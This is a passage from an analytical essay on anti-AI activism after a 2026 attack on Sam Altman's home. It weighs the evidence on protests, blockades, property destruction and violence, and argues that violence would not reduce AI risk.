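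The best-documented criticism from the industry after the attack was milder than PauseAI's complaint might suggest. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on AI safety there, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". He took a more favourable view after reading Lehane's full remarks, because Lehane had also said that people had legitimate reasons to question AI. OpenAI's official statement called robust debate part of a healthy democracy. These statements do not show that the company used the attack to campaign for restrictions on lawful protest.

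News coverage sometimes tied peaceful opposition to violence. CNN's headline described a "dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement", although the article, by Duffy, called the attackers a fringe. Wilkins presented the Montreal vandalism as a small example of popular anger that politicians had ignored. CNN's framing may harm moderates through assimilation. Wilkins's might help them if officials responded to the anger, but it treats ten vandals as representatives of the public. Elmore expects people to tell the groups apart more easily as they learn about AI. The pro-life movement's experience is less encouraging, since its largest organisation was still avoiding association with a killer a decade after the first murder.

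### Security and the monitoring of activists

AI companies were already worried about their employees' safety. OpenAI had long encouraged staff to remove their badges before leaving the office, according to Duffy.

In September 2026, The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Its evidence came from job advertisements and interviews with senior security officials. It said the company was watching for activists near its executives and protests near its property, trying to predict incidents, and in some cases reporting suspects to police before any crime had occurred. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish report, says the company rejects the allegations.

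The clearest evidence in the Common Dreams report supports its least controversial claim, that Anthropic was tracking protests, which is very different from predicting crimes. The report quotes an Anthropic security manager who said on a podcast that an outside service had given an hour's warning of a change in a protest's timing, so that executives could avoid it.

The manager said the protest took place "last year", which means 2025 at the latest. Some monitoring therefore began before the attack on Altman's home, though the attack may have given companies a reason to expand it. If The American Prospect is right about the rest, lawful campaigners may also face more surveillance because of threats they did not make. GNET (2026) warns that the attack could inspire imitators, so companies also have a real security problem.

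### Data centres and resignations

Opponents of data centres can ask a local council to reject a particular building, which is a more concrete target than a worldwide pause. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, found a "sharp escalation" in the second quarter of 2025, with local activists increasingly working together. By mid-August 2026, social opposition threatened about $130 billion of investment in American data centres, according to Wilkins.

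That figure covers investment at risk, not projects that councils had rejected, and a company may still win approval after a delay. Still, it is easier to connect a protest with a council's decision on one site than with a change in national AI policy. During the campaign, police have arrested scores of people who protested or defied officials at local meetings.

Even a successful local campaign may do little to reduce the risks PauseAI cares about. Residents who object to water use might accept a data centre with a better cooling system, or be satisfied if it moves to another town. Neither outcome would slow the development of dangerous models for long.

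Resignations put a different kind of pressure on the companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". In its newsletter that month, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit.

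Coxon's warning may have carried weight because it came from an insider who had given up a job to make it. The warning shows that AI critics can attract attention without blocking a door or damaging anything. But no study has measured how much of the attention came from the resignations, and few campaigners have a job at a leading AI company to resign from. Coxon later joined the November protest outside Anthropic, where the arrests and a former employee's presence were both newsworthy.

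### Did any of this change public opinion?

In a poll published by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. A month earlier, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that 52 percent of Americans worried about AI. The two figures measure different opinions, so the 12-point gap does not show that concern rose.

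These polls don't show how the attack on Altman's home affected opinion either, because they have the same limits as the single abortion poll from 1993. By October, Americans had also seen six more months of new AI products, disputes over data centres and worries about jobs, as well as the first resignations.

Concern was also growing, at least in Britain, before any of the attacks of 2026. Transformer reports that 72 percent of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023.

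High concern does not prove that the violence was harmless either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in March 58 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and that other events alone would have raised the figure to 68 percent by October. If the attack lowered the October figure by 4 points, it would still be 64 percent, 6 points higher than in March. The same rise could occur if the attack added 4 points or had no effect, and other events accounted for the rest.

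The AP-NORC question also measured views on the pace of AI, not views of the people campaigning to slow it. As with Just Stop Oil in Britain, Americans could share the campaigners' concern and still distrust Stop AI, confuse it with PauseAI, or oppose a bill that either group supports.

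## What does the evidence imply for people campaigning about AI risk?

The evidence gives AI campaigners strong reasons to reject violence and fairly good reasons not to destroy property, but it does not settle whether peaceful blockades help or harm. Nor can it show whether campaigners should build a mass movement or work quietly with officials, because no study has compared those strategies for a cause like AI. But each strategy depends on certain conditions, some of which are missing for AI.

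### Four strategies

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues against building a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He says a movement needs a fixed demand, while experts keep changing their minds about which policies would reduce the danger. People would also join for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, and might pull the movement towards those causes. Politicians might then stop treating public concern as genuine. Leicht credits grassroots opposition for the vote by 99 US senators to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. If AI safety groups had organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. He prefers expert advocacy, backed by narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

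PauseAI wants a large, lawful movement. Da Rui and Fournes set out its case in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, starting with politicians who agree in private but do nothing. At the group's conference in Brussels, a member of the European Parliament supported its position but asked for more public backing. PauseAI therefore wants to organise voters whom politicians can count, and have that organisation ready if an event suddenly makes many more people care. It leaves most policy drafting to others. It rallies people behind a single demand, a pause under a binding treaty, because it thinks a movement can't unite around a list of technical options.

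Stop AI calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation and wants governments to permanently ban AI that is smarter than humans. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes its website as saying that nonviolent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* describes a plan for protesters to go to trial and plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If they won, they hoped to be free to keep blocking OpenAI's doors.

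Some people on AI safety forums argue that moderates need a fringe that the authorities fear. They reason that a government can safely ignore a mild movement. But if a destructive group is recruiting from the same movement, ignoring the moderates drives more people into that group, so compromise becomes the safer choice. People who hold this view may want to stay moderate themselves while hoping the fringe survives.

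### Does a feared fringe strengthen moderates?

Of the 57 successful nonviolent uprisings that Chenoweth and Schock counted, 35 had no violent flank. Supporters of this argument, who cite Gandhi and Martin Luther King, are therefore wrong about uprisings when they claim that every successful nonviolent movement had a fringe of this kind, at least if the fringe has to be armed. The main American civil rights laws also came before most of the large riots, and King's own movement had already created a crisis through illegal but nonviolent sit-ins and marches.

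Attacks also give moderates bargaining leverage only if the moderates can stop them. Belgioioso and colleagues linked terrorism to concessions only in movements with a central leadership, and AI campaigners have none. PauseAI, for example, can ban someone from its forum, but it can't promise that a stranger won't attack anybody.

The argument is stronger for a fringe that only obstructs, because the organisers of a blockade can call it off. Protests and a boycott led Staples to work with a moderate environmental group, and an AI company might likewise prefer PauseAI to Stop AI. But Staples could change its suppliers and keep selling paper, while PauseAI wants the leading AI companies to stop their most important work. Moderates who asked for safety tests or outside inspections would have more to gain from such pressure, since a company could agree to those demands and stay in business.

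### Can the public tell the groups apart?

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if people can clearly tell the two apart. He thinks this is unlikely for AI, where few people know the field well and the same funders may support both protest groups and policy organisations. The names are also easy to confuse, since PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are three separate organisations. In the experiments that found a benefit to moderates, participants read clear descriptions of two groups, which made them much easier to tell apart than the groups in this movement are for people following the news.

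Opponents can add to the confusion. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Tan's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* called the suspect a "PauseAI member", which the group denies, and described the violence as the predictable result of an ideology.

This seems to support Leicht, but avoiding a movement may not protect experts either. According to *You can't trust violence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, critics blamed the AI safety community in general for the attack. Warnings from experts and company executives could also inspire an attacker. Altman responded to the attack by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that he had warned in 2015 that superhuman AI might end humanity.

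*Don't associate AI safety with activism*, another LessWrong post, claims that even PauseAI's lawful protests do harm because they remind people of activists who damage art and block roads. It offers no data, and the best evidence suggests otherwise. Germans became slightly more concerned about climate change after lawful school-strike marches, and peaceful civil rights protests probably won votes for the Democrats. The risk of guilt by association justifies keeping away from violent people, but it is a weak reason for moderates to avoid lawful protest.

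### Are onlookers sympathetic?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. That should help any lawful campaign to slow it down, but it may not make them forgive radicals. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so an activist who broke the law to prevent extinction would be appealing to the concern that the fewest people share.

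Transformer also reports that many social media users cheered the attack on Altman's home, while people who work on AI safety condemned it. The cheering is poor evidence that the public would support violence. People who choose to comment may not represent the public, and someone who enjoys seeing a rich executive frightened may not want to stop AI research.

Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. A coalition built on those issues would be larger and attract more sympathy than one built on extinction risk. It would also make Leicht's worry about capture more serious, because Congress could satisfy most of the coalition with laws on jobs and child safety that didn't restrict dangerous research.

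### Does the campaign need numbers or trust?

Wide participation is the best-supported explanation for the success of nonviolent uprisings. That favours PauseAI's plan over one that relies on a few experts or people willing to go to prison. But PauseAI is still tiny. By its own account, it had raised less than $600,000 since 2023, and the largest AI safety protest it had organised drew 300 people. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that countries agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing. That seems right, but the earlier moratoria show that expert persuasion has sometimes been enough.

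AI campaigners also depend more than most movements on the trust of a small number of people, including engineers and officials. Engineers can see problems that outsiders can't, and they can refuse to build something or warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Officials have to listen to technical arguments they may not be able to check themselves.

Even peaceful activism can damage this trust. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* warns that activists are drawn to stories about enemies because such stories attract attention. Engineers have less reason to talk to protesters who call them murderers. But protest does not have to alienate insiders. Coxon, for example, joined the November demonstration outside Anthropic.

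Violence would probably do much more damage. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that companies would end outside audits, shut out people with safety concerns and treat critics on their own staff as security threats. It also expects China's government to refuse contact with any movement linked to violence, which would make a treaty harder to reach. These predictions aren't based on data, but the ones about companies are plausible because companies have already increased security and reportedly monitor activists. Violence would hurt Leicht's strategy most, since it depends almost entirely on access and credibility.

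### Violence, property destruction and blockades

Attacks on people by individuals or small groups have a poor record in campaigns to change a law. The closest precedent is the violence against abortion clinics, which helped to pass a law against the anti-abortion movement's own peaceful protesters and left its moderates explaining themselves for years. Unarmed violence brought some gains in Egypt in 2011 and Los Angeles in 1992, but both cases involved large crowds, so neither suggests that a lone attacker could achieve the same.

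There is less evidence on property destruction. Of the climate experiments that included it among other extreme tactics, one found a small gain for moderates and a larger French one found none.

Campaigners also disagree about whether property destruction counts as violence. *You can't trust violence* argues that it should, because many people already see it that way, confrontations over property can escalate, and fires can hurt people. The post would exclude graffiti, and says that Stop AI also counts attacks on property as violence. The broad definition is sensible for a movement that depends on public opinion, since arguing about what "violence" means can't improve the movement's reputation. Property destruction also achieves little, because damaging one company doesn't stop the others.

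Peaceful disruption, such as a blockade, tends to win publicity but make the group less popular, so a reasonable campaigner could decide either way about using it. AI risk already received a surge of attention in September 2026, so more publicity may be less useful now. But extinction still ranks low among people's worries, so a blockade that drew attention to that danger in particular might still help.

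Chenoweth and Stephan's book, which Stop AI's members liked to cite, gives the group less support than it appears to, because the research is about mass uprisings. In a country the size of the United States, an average nonviolent campaign since 2010 would have drawn more than 4 million people at its peak, while the November protest outside Anthropic drew a little over 100. The necessity defence is also risky to rely on. Stop AI admits in its own post that climate activists have had mixed results with it, and one acquittal would not normally oblige another court to excuse the next blockade.

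### Do higher stakes justify violence?

Critics often say that anyone who truly expects AI to cause extinction ought to approve of violence. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* bases this argument on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences and so can justify more extreme responses to larger harms. A campaigner who thinks peaceful politics has failed would then seem to have no reason to avoid violence. The article accepts that leading campaigners have condemned violence, but says none has answered this argument.

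Several have answered it. The size of a danger does not determine whether an act would reduce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, compares violence to killing puppies in order to cure a child's cancer. It would not work however certain the diagnosis was. Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), explains why he thinks the same is true of AI:

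1. Companies can replace any executive or researcher. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would appoint somebody else.
2. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the computer chips it no longer needed.
3. Stopping 5 percent of research would not prevent 5 percent of the deaths. It would delay the same outcome slightly.
4. Only a ban that applies everywhere would help, and only governments can agree on one and enforce it.

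A commenter objected that the puppies make the comparison too easy, because an attacker probably believes he is striking at a cause of the problem and gaining time. The objection is fair, but the list above addresses that belief directly. The same list applies to peaceful tactics, which also have to help bring about rules that bind every company.

#### A small calculation

Suppose that *N* lives are at stake. Let *b* be the expected fall in the risk of extinction from an attack's helpful effects, *h* the expected rise from its harmful effects, and *c* the direct harm to victims and others. The expected number of lives saved is then

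*N* × (*b* − *h*) − *c*.

*N* multiplies the harmful effects of the attack as well as the helpful ones, so if *h* is greater than *b*, higher stakes make the attack worse. The argument can seem persuasive because *c* looks tiny beside a huge *N*.

As an invented example, suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, perhaps by frightening a company into caution, and a 30 percent chance of raising it by 0.5 points, perhaps by wrecking treaty negotiations. The expected reduction is 0.05 points and the expected increase is 0.15, so on average the attack raises the risk by 0.1 points.

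| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Balance before direct harm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 500 | 1,500 | −1,000 |
| 8 billion | 4 million | 12 million | −8 million |

With these numbers, the attack would reduce the risk on balance only if its chance of helping were above 15 percent. The figures are invented, so they can't prove that violence fails, but they show that its defenders would need evidence that it reduces the risk on balance. The size of the danger is not evidence of that.

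The phrase "even at poor odds" is misleading because a failed attack can leave everyone in more danger than before. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* makes this point to people who believe they have nothing left to lose. Even if extinction were 98 percent likely, a rise to 99 percent would halve humanity's chance of survival. Much of that remaining chance might depend on governments cooperating, which violence could prevent.

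The evidence does not measure *b* or *h* for AI. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader who had reviewed research on protests was 80 percent confident that violent protests probably don't work, but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. Someone could reasonably hold both views. Neither view supports the argument from stakes, because an attack that does nothing to reduce the risk still hurts its victims.

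### What if there is too little time for peaceful methods?

The best reply is that past movements had time to wait. The campaign against *Roe v. Wade* took almost 50 years. Da Rui and Fournes hope to reach critical mass in two or three years, and dangerous AI might arrive before then. Averages could also mislead in an extreme case. About a quarter of armed uprisings succeeded, and none of the movements in the data was trying to prevent human extinction. Perhaps violence would work here even though it usually fails, or perhaps peaceful methods would have no chance, so that even a small chance of succeeding through violence would be better.

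Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubts the averages, arguing that victorious movements hide their violence afterwards and that academic journals do not want to publish evidence that violence works. The first point could be true of some movements, but the second is exaggerated, because researchers have published studies that link terrorism to concessions and riots to reform.

Time is short, but even if peaceful methods have little chance of succeeding before the deadline, that does not make violence more likely to work. A short deadline also leaves little time to recover from a backlash. Pro-life activists waited more than 30 years for a president who would pardon people convicted under the clinic access law. An AI movement that lost the trust of officials and engineers this year might not regain it in time.

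If AI is too unusual for averages from past cases to apply, those cases give no reason to think that violence would reduce the risk. Most of what is known about AI makes violence less likely to reduce it. If one developer stopped, several companies and at least two powerful states could continue, and the race might be more dangerous if the developer that stopped had been the most careful. A lasting solution needs cooperation from the governments and experts whom violence would frighten or offend.

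People who feel certain that their own case is the exception should also consider that some of those who killed abortion doctors felt the same way. They believed that they were stopping mass murder and that ordinary politics had failed. If many frightened people each judge whether an attack would help, the one who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated its benefits.

Yudkowsky argues that no single attack could stop AI, and he also cites the better record of nonviolent movements. The first argument is stronger, because the evidence on nonviolent movements is limited.

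### Does disowning violence protect moderates?

Disowning violence probably gives moderates some protection, but no study has tested this directly for AI groups. PauseAI's policy is to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence and to refuse to ally with them. Da Rui and Fournes say the damage from being associated with such people is reversible if the group acts fast and catastrophic if it does not. They present this as a judgment, without evidence.

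Historical cases are mixed on whether condemning violence helps moderates. Moderates in the Philippines and Albania condemned violence and later made gains. But condemnation did not spare South African campaigners from harsher laws in 1952, or end the National Right to Life Committee's association with killers. Too much else was happening in each case to isolate the effect of condemnation. Together, the cases suggest that it helps with people who are willing to distinguish between groups, but does little to stop opponents who want to blame everyone.

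The attack on Altman's home fits this pattern. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that PauseAI rejected the suspect and denied he was a member, but Tan called him one anyway.

One reason to doubt a condemnation of violence is that people can easily issue one without meaning it. Yudkowsky points out that if a public denial were always enough, a leader could secretly send assassins and then disown them. Society therefore has some reason to distrust any faction that appears to benefit from violence. If officials suspected that moderates privately hoped to benefit from a feared fringe while keeping their distance from it, they would have good reason to doubt the moderates' condemnations.

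Actions that require a sacrifice should be more convincing. Stop AI warned the authorities about its own co-founder, and *You can't trust violence* says its author phoned AI companies' security teams about him. In an earlier case, the Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. The Center lost a member of staff, but it could show it had acted before any attack.

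Campaigners may not need to denounce nonviolent lawbreaking as they denounce violence. Friends of the Earth supported Just Stop Oil's activists in court, and there is little sign that the association hurt Friends of the Earth. PauseAI could refuse to join Stop AI's blockades without denouncing them. Condemning a sit-in as strongly as an attempted murder would also make it harder for the public to see the difference.

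Researchers could test all this cheaply with a survey experiment. Participants would read about an attack by a stranger who had used a moderate AI group's forum. In different versions of the story, the group would say nothing, condemn the attack, or condemn it and explain that it had already banned the attacker and warned the police. Participants would then say what they thought of the group and of a proposed AI law, which would show whether disowning violence protects the cause as well as the organisation.
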